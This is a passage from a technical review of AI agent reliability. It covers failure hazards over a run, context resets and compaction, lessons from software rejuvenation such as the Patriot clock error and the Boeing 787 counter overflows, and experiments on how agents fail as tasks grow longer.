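Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat attempts as independent only once the task is fixed. In their example, the agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of the tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, so its chance on a task drawn at random is 35%. After one failure, the task is more likely to be a hard one, and the chance that the next attempt at it succeeds falls to 25%. After two failures, it is 21%. In the pooled results, the agent would therefore seem to get worse with each failure, although its chance of success on any given task never changes.

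Real differences between tasks can be larger. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and sometimes solved the other 35. If each attempt had independently had the agent's overall success rate of 19.5%, it would have solved about 82% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 35%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes this shortfall more generally. If success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, the chance that all n attempts fail eventually shrinks as a power of n. This is slower than the geometric decline that independent attempts at a common success rate would give.

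Renewal theory assumes that each session after a reset is independent of the last, but a reset does not give the agent a new task, so a hard project stays hard. Suppose half of all projects have a constant hazard of 0.02 failures per hour and half have 0.002. The average ten-hour session succeeds 90% of the time. If sessions were independent, 17% of projects would get through 17 sessions, or 170 hours, without a failure. The true share is 37%, the average of 71% for the easy projects and 3% for the hard ones. Renewal theory also ignores that a project with one failure is probably a hard one, which makes its next session more likely to fail.

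The same mixture distorts measurements of the hazard. Hard projects fail early, so the survivors are increasingly the easy ones. The hazard across all projects starts at 0.011 per hour and falls to about 0.0046 after 100 hours, even though no agent becomes less likely to fail as it ages. An operator who attributed this decline to the agents' age would conclude, by the reasoning of the previous section, that resets do harm. The selection of easy projects can also hide real wear in the context. Estimates of the hazard therefore have to compare runs of the same task or model the differences between tasks.

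Experiments that fix the task and change only the history show contamination clearly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted different rates of error in the earlier turns of a simple, repetitive task and measured accuracy at turn 100. More errors in the history led to more errors later, even in larger models. However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. Contamination may also lower success rates by different factors on different tasks, whereas a single s₁ suggests a common factor. *Pigeonholing* (2026) ran each problem 50 times with and without earlier mistakes in the context. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a problem with two mistakes present and its accuracy without them was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

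Clearing the failed attempt does not guarantee an independent retry either. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four candidate actions, their average probability of repeating a failed tool call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the context. But when one of these models worked through 24 tasks, deleting the failed step raised the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one from 31% to 80%, and the model solved no more tasks. Because the model always chose its most probable next word, restoring the earlier context led it to make the same mistake again. Random sampling would prevent some of these repetitions. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure roughly halved them, although the size of that effect is uncertain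 with so few tasks.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compares keeping a failed exchange with removing it at the same point in the conversation, in 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Neither choice was best for every model. Removing the exchange made Llama models much worse at stopping when an error could not be fixed, and keeping it while adding a new user message avoided this. Yang's advice to clear the context before every retry is therefore too general. It holds if the retry is an independent attempt with the original chance of success, but these experiments show cases where the retry is not.

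### What a fixed-length summary can carry

Even a reset that removes all contamination has to pass on what the next session needs. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) works out how long a summary has to be to do this. In its setting, a condenser turns the history into a message of at most B bits, without knowing what question will be asked later. An interpreter then answers the question from the message alone. For an agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

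This is the same as one-way communication, a standard problem in theoretical computer science. Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question, and Alice may send Bob a single message. The condenser corresponds to Alice and the interpreter to Bob, so any method for one problem works for the other, with the same message length and the same errors. So the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is as long as the shortest such message. Computer scientists know that length for many kinds of question.

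Suppose an agent has recorded which N software packages a project uses, out of U possible ones. Someone may later ask whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could consist of any single package, so a summary that always supports a correct answer must identify the whole set. This takes at least N log₂(U/N) bits. For 500 packages out of a million, that is about 5,500 bits, or roughly 690 characters at eight bits each. A summary can easily hold that much, but the minimum grows almost in proportion to the number of packages, and using a better model does not reduce it.

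The method of compaction also matters. Some software keeps some of the old messages and deletes the rest, while other software replaces them with new text, such as a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that selecting messages can need far more space than writing a summary. In their example, a summary can record which of n possible items are present with one bit per item, while selection may have to keep all the items in full, at log₂ n bits each. For 1,024 items, the summary takes 1,024 bits and selection may take 10,240.

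These minimums hold for any summarizer, but a language model may need far more than the minimum. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's compaction service with the model Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context, about 500,000 tokens, and told the model they would later ask it whether particular addresses were on the list. After compaction they asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list. In three runs with different samples, the error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list in the context, the error rate was 2%.

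The summaries were about 14 kilobits long, or roughly 1,800 characters. At that size, a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time. The lowest possible error rate for any method that never misses a listed address is about 26%. Much of the loss therefore came from how the model used the space. It described the list in general terms, mentioning phishing pages, ordinary websites and many addresses about Quebec, but recorded almost nothing about which addresses were on it. Tirmazi and colleagues caution that they tested one service on one kind of question. An agent's history is usually less arbitrary than a random sample of web addresses, and its later questions are easier to predict.

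The theory covers a single compaction, which is the most favorable case. Agents usually compact the previous summary together with the newer messages, because going back to the full history is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that using Claude Fable 5 to turn 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. A later compaction cannot recover what an earlier one dropped, and Codex shows users a warning that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

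A note of fixed length also becomes less adequate as the project grows. Suppose a perfectly coded 10,000-bit note has to support the same kind of membership questions, half of them about recorded items. The formula behind the 26% limit, ½ × 2^(−B/N), gives an error rate of 0.05% with 1,000 items to record, 12.5% with 5,000 and 25% with 10,000. The boundary loss p, which the earlier formulas hold constant, could therefore rise over a long project even if every reset clears the context completely. Longer notes would delay this, and the agent would avoid it by searching exact lists kept in files.

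## Evidence from ordinary software: planned restarts before failure

Engineers deliberately restarted programs that were still working long before anyone reset an AI agent. In some cases, the cause of failure is known down to the arithmetic, so the risk certainly rose with running time.

### How a program ages

Software aging is the gradual decline of a program that runs without interruption. The state the program builds up in memory gets worse, even though its code stays the same. A program with a memory leak keeps requesting memory without releasing it. Fragmentation leaves the free memory in pieces too small to use. Individually harmless rounding errors add up over millions of calculations.

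In *Proactive management of software aging* (2001), Castelli, Harper and colleagues at IBM put a large database under a heavy load. Its memory use rose from 45% of the limit to 100% in ten hours, after which the database usually crashed or hung. Recovery required a full reboot and reconstructing the data. They had heard that in normal use, memory takes more than a week to run out in this way.

*A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* presents a mathematical model in which the failure rate rises as leaks accumulate and tends to a constant without them. Programs written by language models age too. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) ran four applications for 50 hours, and memory use grew in all of them. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) ran applications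 for 48 hours, and memory use grew in most of them. However, human-written programs showed similar trends. Resetting an agent's context does not restart any such program the agent has left running.

### When a restart pays

*Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) proposed stopping an aging program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state, preferably when it has little to do. It also described a reusable module that the team built for this at AT&T Bell Labs, and the module's use in a system that collected telephone billing data.

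Their model has four states. A program starts out robust and moves to a degraded state at rate a. From there it either fails, at rate λ, or the operator restarts it, at rate ρ. Recovery from a failure takes R hours on average and a planned restart takes d hours, and both return the program to the robust state. By the renewal-reward theorem, the downtime per hour of work is

a(λR + ρd) / (a + λ + ρ).

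As ρ grows from zero, this expression moves steadily from aλR/(a + λ), the downtime without restarts, toward ad, the downtime if the operator restarts the program the moment it degrades. Restarting therefore pays if

d/R < λ/(a + λ),

and in that case the operator should do it immediately. The right side is the share of an unattended program's life that it spends in the robust state. Suppose a program stays robust for 240 hours on average and then lasts another 60 before it fails. The share is 0.8, so if recovery takes two hours, a planned restart pays as long as it takes less than 1.6 hours.

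An hour of planned downtime may also be cheaper than an hour of unplanned downtime. If the two cost c_r and c_f, restarting pays when c_r < g × c_f, where

g = λ(a + 1/d) / [λ(a + 1/R) + a/R].

This threshold comes from Huang and colleagues, as reported in *A CTMDP Modeling for Multi-Stage Software Aging and Rejuvenation* (Wang and Machida, 2024), which prints the inequality with the two costs swapped. With ten-minute restarts, g is 9.5 in the example, so planned restarts would still lower the total cost even if an hour of planned downtime cost nine times as much as an hour of downtime from a failure.

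This analysis assumes that the operator can see when the program degrades. If the operator knows only how long the program has been running, the hazard starts at zero and levels off at the smaller of the two rates, here 1/240 per hour. By the availability condition derived earlier for age replacement, a fixed schedule then helps only if a restart takes less than one fifth as long as a recovery. For an operator who can see the degradation, the limit is four fifths. The table uses ten-minute restarts and two-hour recoveries, a ratio of one twelfth, which is below both limits.

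| Policy | Downtime per 1,000 hours of work |
|---|---|
| No planned restarts | 6.7 hours |
| Restart every 82 hours, the best fixed schedule | 5.4 hours |
| Restart on degradation, 90% of cases detected | 1.4 hours |
| Restart on degradation, all cases detected | 0.7 hours |

In *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (2000), Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi extended the model to failure rates that change within the degraded state. If the rate keeps rising there, the best policy may be to wait a fixed time before restarting. They also pointed out that researchers had assumed particular distributions of failure times, such as the Weibull, without validating them for software aging. Their method estimates the best schedule directly from recorded failure times. For agents, too, the Weibull is a convenient assumption that has not been validated.

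### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot missile battery guarding the air base never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to a clock error that grew the longer the system ran.

The Patriot's computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count to a real number, but its 24-bit registers could not hold the result exactly. The error grew in proportion to how long the computer had been running, and it shifted the region of sky where the radar looked for its target.

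| Hours since start | Clock error | Displacement of the search region |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 meters |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 meters |
| 48 | 0.16 seconds | 330 meters |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 meters |

After about 20 hours, a Scud fell outside the region. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Rebooting every eight hours would have taken the battery out of service for about 0.3% of the time and kept the displacement to 55 meters or less. Each reboot would have removed the fault completely, because the fault lay entirely in a number that the reboot erased.

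The Army had the data it needed to choose a restart interval. Two weeks before the attack, Israel had reported that the search region shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot loses its target at a shift of 50%, which it would reach after 20 hours if the shift grew linearly. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours at each site. On February 21 the project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. Castelli and colleagues write that operators had been advised to restart every eight hours, but GAO's account of the warning contains no such figure. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

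The Israeli data existed because Israeli commanders attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown.

### The Boeing 787

Boeing found a similar fault in its 787 airliner during laboratory testing. A software counter in each generator control unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into a failsafe mode. If an airline had switched on the four main units together, all four would go into failsafe mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all AC power, even in flight. Having four units doesn't protect against a fault that depends on running time if they all started together.

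The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a directive in the Federal Register (2015). Airlines had to switch off each 787's electrical power at least every 120 days, less than half the time to overflow. The FAA estimated that each switch-off would take one hour of labor and cost $85 per aircraft. It called the switch-offs an interim measure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced them with new software, which took five hours to install.

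*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2020) required airlines to resume cycling the power after another fault came to light. A function that detects out-of-date flight data could stop working after 51 days. If a network switch also failed, the pilots might see false airspeed, altitude or engine readings displayed as valid. The old 120-day schedule would not have prevented this. Regular restarts protect only against faults that take longer than the restart interval to develop, so an interval calculated from one known fault may be too long to prevent a faster one that the operator has overlooked.

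In both the Patriot and the 787, the danger was negligible until the system had run for a certain time without a restart, and severe after that. Engineers could calculate that time from the code, so they could choose a safe restart interval comfortably below it without failure statistics. An agent's operator can't make such a calculation and has to estimate the hazard from runs that went wrong.

### Restarting by the clock or by measurement

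A fixed schedule restarts healthy programs along with degraded ones. The alternative is to monitor memory or some other resource and restart the program when that resource is about to run out. Andrzejak and Silva (2007) say it is widely understood that this approach gives higher availability at lower cost.

Castelli and colleagues compared the two approaches for clusters of servers, in which spare machines take over when one fails or restarts. They had built a monitoring program for IBM's servers that fits a trend to each resource and warns the operator when one is about to run out. Their comparison used a mathematical model that assumes the monitor catches 90% of degraded machines. The figures give the remaining downtime as a share of the downtime without planned restarts.

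| Cluster | Best fixed schedule | Restart on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One spare machine | 74–76% | 38–39% |
| Two spare machines | 2–5% | 15% |

With one spare, prediction clearly works better. With two, a restart rarely interrupts the service, so the operator can restart each machine about once an hour, rather than once every 100 hours with one spare. Machines then spend very little time in the degraded state. The monitor, by contrast, misses one degraded machine in ten, and in the model a missed machine runs until it fails. Castelli and colleagues left out false alarms, which would make prediction perform worse. They also warn that when downtime is this low, other kinds of fault would probably matter more than aging.

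Frequent scheduled restarts are therefore best when a restart takes little time and disrupts little, and measurement becomes more useful as restarts become slower or more disruptive. Measurement seems more useful for agents, because each reset takes time and tokens and can itself cause a failure. But measurement only helps if the measured quantity predicts failure. IBM's team found that the programs that aged usually exhausted the same few resources, each with a known limit. Software that compacts an agent's context acts on the token count, which shows how much room is left but not how close the agent is to a mistake.

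### Saving progress and clearing faults

A program that fails on the sixth day of a week-long computation may have to start again from the beginning. Operators prevent this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the program's state from which it can resume.

Young published the standard rule for how often to save in 1974. Let a checkpoint take δ hours and let M be the mean time between failures. Saving every τ hours uses up a fraction δ/τ of the working time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which adds a loss of τ/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when

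τ = √(2δM).

Take the agent from the earlier comparison that has a constant hazard and a mean life of 89 hours, and suppose that saving its work takes 0.1 hours. The best interval is √(2 × 0.1 × 89), or 4.2 hours. Daly refined the rule in 2006 to allow for failures during a save and for several failures within one interval. For δ below 2M, Daly's version is

τ = √(2δM) × [1 + ⅓√(δ/2M) + ⅑(δ/2M)] − δ.

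This gives 4.15 hours instead of 4.22, a negligible difference. If each save took two hours, it would give 17.6 hours, compared with 18.9 from Young's rule.

Suppose this agent has 168 hours of work to do and recovers from failures instantly. Without checkpoints, it would need 499 hours on average, because every failure would send it back to the start. If it saved its progress every 4.2 hours, it would finish in about 176 hours. It would still fail about twice, because saving does not change the hazard.

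Saving progress is thus worthwhile whenever failures destroy work, while clearing faults is worthwhile only if the hazard rises with age. The two are easy to confuse because their formulas are similar. The best save interval and the best reset interval for a linearly rising hazard both contain a square root, and both balance a fixed loss per break against a loss that grows with the interval. That growing loss is repeated work for saves and extra failures for resets. An operator can therefore set the two intervals separately, for example by having an agent commit its code every hour and resetting its context only once a day.

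Garg, Huang and colleagues, in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, describe checkpointing as corrective and rejuvenation as preventive, and combine them to shorten long computations. A checkpoint that saves all of a program's memory includes the leaked memory, so restoring it brings the aging back. To avoid this, the program has to save only the data it needs and rebuild the rest.

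### Exact state and handoff notes

An agent's handoff note is a selection of this kind. As with a program, the reset can help even if nobody has found the cause of the trouble. A program differs in that the programmer decides in advance which variables to save, and each restored variable has exactly the value it had before. A checksum can confirm that the copy is intact. For a program with a well-tested restart procedure, the boundary loss can be close to zero.

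A language model decides what goes into a handoff note while the work is under way, and the next session has to interpret it. If the note calls the payments module's public interface "stable", the old session may have meant that the operator had forbidden changes to it, or only that nobody had made any. The new session can't use a checksum to find out which meaning is right. The session that writes the note is also the one the operator no longer trusts. Rebooting a Patriot corrected its clock however large the error had become, but an agent that has come to believe something false may write it into the note as a fact.

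## Experiments: does an agent's risk of failure rise as it runs?

Scheduled resets help only if an agent's risk of failing at the next step rises as it runs, for reasons that a reset removes. Most published results are only indirect evidence on this, because researchers usually record whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong. A few experiments come closer to measuring this risk by scoring every step or changing what the agent sees of its own past, though mostly on simple artificial tasks.

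### Success on longer tasks

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord proposed that a constant hazard explains METR's results on 170 tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent would run the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it was. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and the time horizon would be a half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it reached that success rate on 15-minute tasks, a difference Ord considered within the margin of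 error.

People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take twelve. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks (Ord's figure of 6.25% is the value for six hours). Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data combine people of different ability.

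Resets would gain nothing if the hazard were constant. Later analyses of METR's data were even less favorable to resets. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a Weibull fit from January 2026 gave shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people, which would mean a falling hazard. In February, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. If so, every reset would return the agent to the period when it is most likely to fail.

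But success rates by task length don't measure how hazard changes as a run goes on. METR counts length in human minutes, and an agent may need many steps for something that takes a person little time, or the reverse. Each task also has only one length, so the data show how often agents finish a two-hour task but not how many were still on course after the first hour. As with the easy and hard projects described earlier, a mixture of tasks can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

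Zhao works out how much the curve leaves open. Suppose that an agent's cumulative hazard on a task of length t is Z(t/η)^β, where Z is the difficulty of that particular task and β is the shape of the hazard within it. METR's fitted curves have the form

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b],

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Zhao proves that any β of at least b can produce this curve, given a suitable spread of difficulties. With b = 0.8, a falling hazard (β = 0.8), a constant one (β = 1) and a rising one (β = 2) all lead to exactly the same curve. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53.

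Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases. The chance that two independent runs both succeed on a task of difficulty Z is

exp[−2Z(t/η)^β] = exp[−Z(2^(1/β) t/η)^β].

The chance that two runs both succeed on tasks of length t therefore equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks of length 2^(1/β) × t. Suppose a single run succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. If two runs both succeed half the time on 30-minute tasks, the hazard is constant (β = 1). If they both succeed half the time on 42-minute tasks, the hazard rises (β = 2), and if that length is 15 minutes, the hazard falls (β = 0.5).

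Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data on individual runs. No model in either release showed a clearly falling hazard. In the older release, the five strongest models, which include OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, showed a rising hazard. Runs launched together may fail together for technical reasons, which would look like a rising hazard, but the result held when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The median estimates for the strongest models correspond to a shape of about 2.6 in the older release and 1.9 in the newer one.

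The newer release gives weaker support. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks on which people had been timed, none of the ten showed one. The analysis also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. Without the second assumption, the result might just mean that tasks become difficult for AI faster than they become time-consuming for people. Settling this would require running the same task at several lengths.

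METR has since tested newer models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A more capable model may fail less often, but its failure rate can still rise during a run, and a time horizon cannot show whether it does.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues that success falls faster with task length than a constant risk per step would imply. The study tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. The models' mean success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour, 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

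The results from Khanal and colleagues don't establish that success rates fall faster than they would under a constant risk of failure. To calculate what a constant risk would give, they assume that the second group of tasks takes twice as many steps as the first, and the third group four times as many. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on the second group, but eight did better than predicted on the third. DeepSeek V3 completed 85% of the third group against a predicted 75%, while Qwen3 30B completed 22% against a predicted 33%.

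The assumed step ratios are also doubtful. Document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. With GLM-4.5 Air, 1% of runs on the shortest tasks ended before the first subtask was complete, compared with 25% on the longest. It is more likely that the long tasks were harder from the start, since these agents never reached the later parts, but Khanal and colleagues take the increase as a sign that errors lead to more errors.

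Khanal and colleagues also recommend a context reset when an agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly, but they didn't test one. Their measure covers five tool calls at a time and is in effect triggered when those calls use at least four different tools. It would miss an agent that keeps repeating the same call.

### Accuracy within a run

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) scored the individual steps of 10,664 runs. The nine models ranged in size from a Llama model with about a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and included older commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All four kinds of task were artificial, so that a program could check the answers exactly. In three, the agent received a series of changes to account balances, reassignments of a variable, or edits to a short string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain, calling a tool at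 each link to discover the next.

In long runs, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises, but accuracy can fall this way even when the hazard is constant. A hazard counts only agents that have not yet failed, whereas these averages include the steps after an agent's first error. That error typically came about a third of the way through the run, and agents rarely recovered from it. If an agent had a constant 5% chance per step of making its first error and got every later step wrong, its mean accuracy over a 30-step run would fall from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten.

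The chain task gives better evidence, because a longer chain is the same task continued. If the hazard were constant, the chance of completing 16 links would be the square of the chance of completing eight.

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | 16 links under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
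| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 7% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

The three largest models succeeded less often than a constant hazard predicts, which suggests a rising hazard, while three others succeeded more often. The remaining models completed no chains of eight or 16 links. All of Mittal's success rates on this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. With so few runs, only the gaps for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B look too large to be chance.

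Across all four kinds of task, a constant risk per step fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped abruptly, as it would if the risk per step rose steeply. So whether the risk rises seems to depend on the model and the task.

Mittal's projections for longer jobs are unusable. Mittal projects a success rate of 42% over eight steps and 24% over a hundred, based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But 0.61⁸ is 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. No single reliability gives both projections, since the first requires 0.90 per step and the second 0.986.

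### Context length, number of steps and uncorrected errors

An agent's hazard could rise for at least three reasons, and a reset does not deal with them equally well.

| Why the hazard might rise | Effect of a reset |
|---|---|
| Context length: the model uses a long text less reliably than a short one, even if everything in it is correct | Removes the cause until the context fills again |
| Number of steps: the job has grown, and each new step depends on more earlier results | Leaves the cause in place, because the next session takes over the same job |
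| An earlier uncorrected error: the agent builds on a false result or imitates its own mistake | Removes the error if it exists only in the context and the handoff note doesn't repeat it |

More steps also mean more chances to fail at a constant risk per step, but in that case the hazard doesn't rise.

Mittal tried to separate the effects of context length and number of steps by presenting the same operations in three ways. One group of agents received one operation per turn and kept the whole history. A second group also received one operation per turn, but had only the recent history and a record of the current state. A third group received all the operations in a single message.

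Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 with the full history and by 0.50 with the shortened history (log-odds slopes of −0.44 and −0.69). This difference is far larger than chance would produce. With a single message, success started lower but declined at about the same rate as with the full history (a slope of −0.40). Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not by context length.

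Shortening the history also removed the agent's earlier work, so the agent had less to check the recorded state against. Each cut was in effect a context boundary, and the steeper decline may be a form of boundary loss. The runs had at most 32 short operations, so even the full histories were probably too short to strain a model. The result is therefore evidence against careless truncation, but only weak evidence about contexts of several hundred thousand tokens.

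*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports the opposite effect. Its models kept a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, and they lasted longer when the software showed them only the most recent turns. The smaller this window, the better they did. In this task, the latest answer contains all the history the next step needs, so cutting earlier turns loses no useful information. A shorter context can help or hurt, depending on whether it still contains what the agent needs.

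In one condition of the same work's experiment with planted errors, described earlier, all of the model's past answers were correct. The error rate in this condition is close to a true hazard, because it is the chance of an error for an agent that has made none so far. Small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so context length alone raised their hazard. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfectly accurate unless the history contained errors.

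Even a history of nothing but wrong answers didn't affect Qwen3 models that reason before answering, perhaps because their written reasoning did not refer back to it. On this task, uncorrected errors raised the hazard of large models that answer directly, but neither errors nor a hundred turns of context had much effect on models that reason. In real work, an agent has more ways to build on a mistake. The researchers estimate that 20% to 48% of the annotated failures on three sets of more realistic agent tasks involved something similar, such as an agent that kept repeating a mistake. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

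A much longer session with a stronger model suggests that a large number of steps does not by itself make an agent more likely to fail. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) had GPT-5.4 work through the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one session, which processed more than 80 million tokens. Over five such sessions, it solved an average of 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. On three other sets of tasks, the difference was at most three percentage points in either direction.

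These results would not reveal a slight decline. With 445 attempts on each side, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points, which is how much the average would drop if the success rate fell steadily by twelve points between the first task and the last.

The session ran for many steps, but its context stayed short because the software deleted older material whenever the context exceeded 80,000 tokens. It started with completed actions whose results were already on disk, and always kept the user's messages. The tasks were also unrelated, so the agent could forget one without harming its work on the next. The experiment therefore didn't test a growing context or a long project in which each step depends on earlier ones. Semenov and Dorofeev also tried a few sequences of related tasks. In the longest, on the Linux kernel, their agent got stuck in a loop while configuring an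 emulator and needed a person's help, but one such case can't show how the hazard changes with age.

The effect of an uncorrected error depends on when it enters and where it remains. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the larger of their two collections, which had 88 of the runs, this mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run, often as a wrong assumption in the plan. The failure appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later.

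Early mistakes don't prove that the risk of making one falls with age, because first mistakes would tend to come early in failed runs even if the risk were constant. If agents make mistakes at a constant rate and each mistake takes time to cause a failure, the hazard of failure starts low and rises with run age, as in Huang and colleagues' model of a program that first degrades and then crashes.

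A reset during the delay could prevent the failure if it removed the mistake. The agents seldom removed the mistake themselves. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the false belief or other fault.

Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state from just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. An AI model made these judgments from the transcripts, and nobody reran the agents to test them. A scheduled reset would probably remove fewer mistakes than restoring the earlier state, because the handoff note comes from a session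 that already contains the mistake. The runs also left almost nothing behind in outside systems, so these estimates are weak evidence about errors in deployed code or a database.

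## Experiments: how resets and compaction change task success

A context boundary can remove an error from an agent's context, but it can also remove information the agent needs, and the agent's final score reflects both effects. Several experiments in 2026 varied when the boundary came, how the software shortened the history, or which model wrote the summary. None reset an agent at different points in one long project, although one came close.

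### Compacting at different context lengths

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) set the coding agent OpenCode to compact at six context lengths between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. After each compaction, the agent had only the system prompt, its own summary and an instruction to continue. Even the user's opening message was lost unless the summary included it, so each compaction resembled a reset with a handoff note.

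The agents worked on three benchmarks. In PaperBench they wrote code to reproduce machine-learning papers. In ProgramBench they rebuilt programs that they could run but whose source code they could not see. In PostTrainBench they trained small language models to do better on a test. The experiment was small, with three papers, two programs and six training tasks, and two runs of each task at each setting.

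| Model | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens | Compactions per run at 380,000 tokens | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | Similar at all lengths |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 | Similar at all lengths |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 | 0.38 at 160,000, about 0.60 from 260,000 up |

The compaction counts are averages over the three benchmarks. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same at every length, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely used enough context to trigger compaction.

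GPT-5.4's steady scores limit how much it could be losing per compaction. If each compaction had an independent 5% chance of ruining a run, 90% of runs would survive two compactions but only 46% would survive fifteen. Even six runs per setting would probably have revealed a drop that large. A 1% chance would lower an average score of 0.60 by only about 0.07 over the same range, which this experiment could easily miss. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the fall from 0.60 to 0.38 over about 26 extra compactions is a loss of roughly 2% per compaction.

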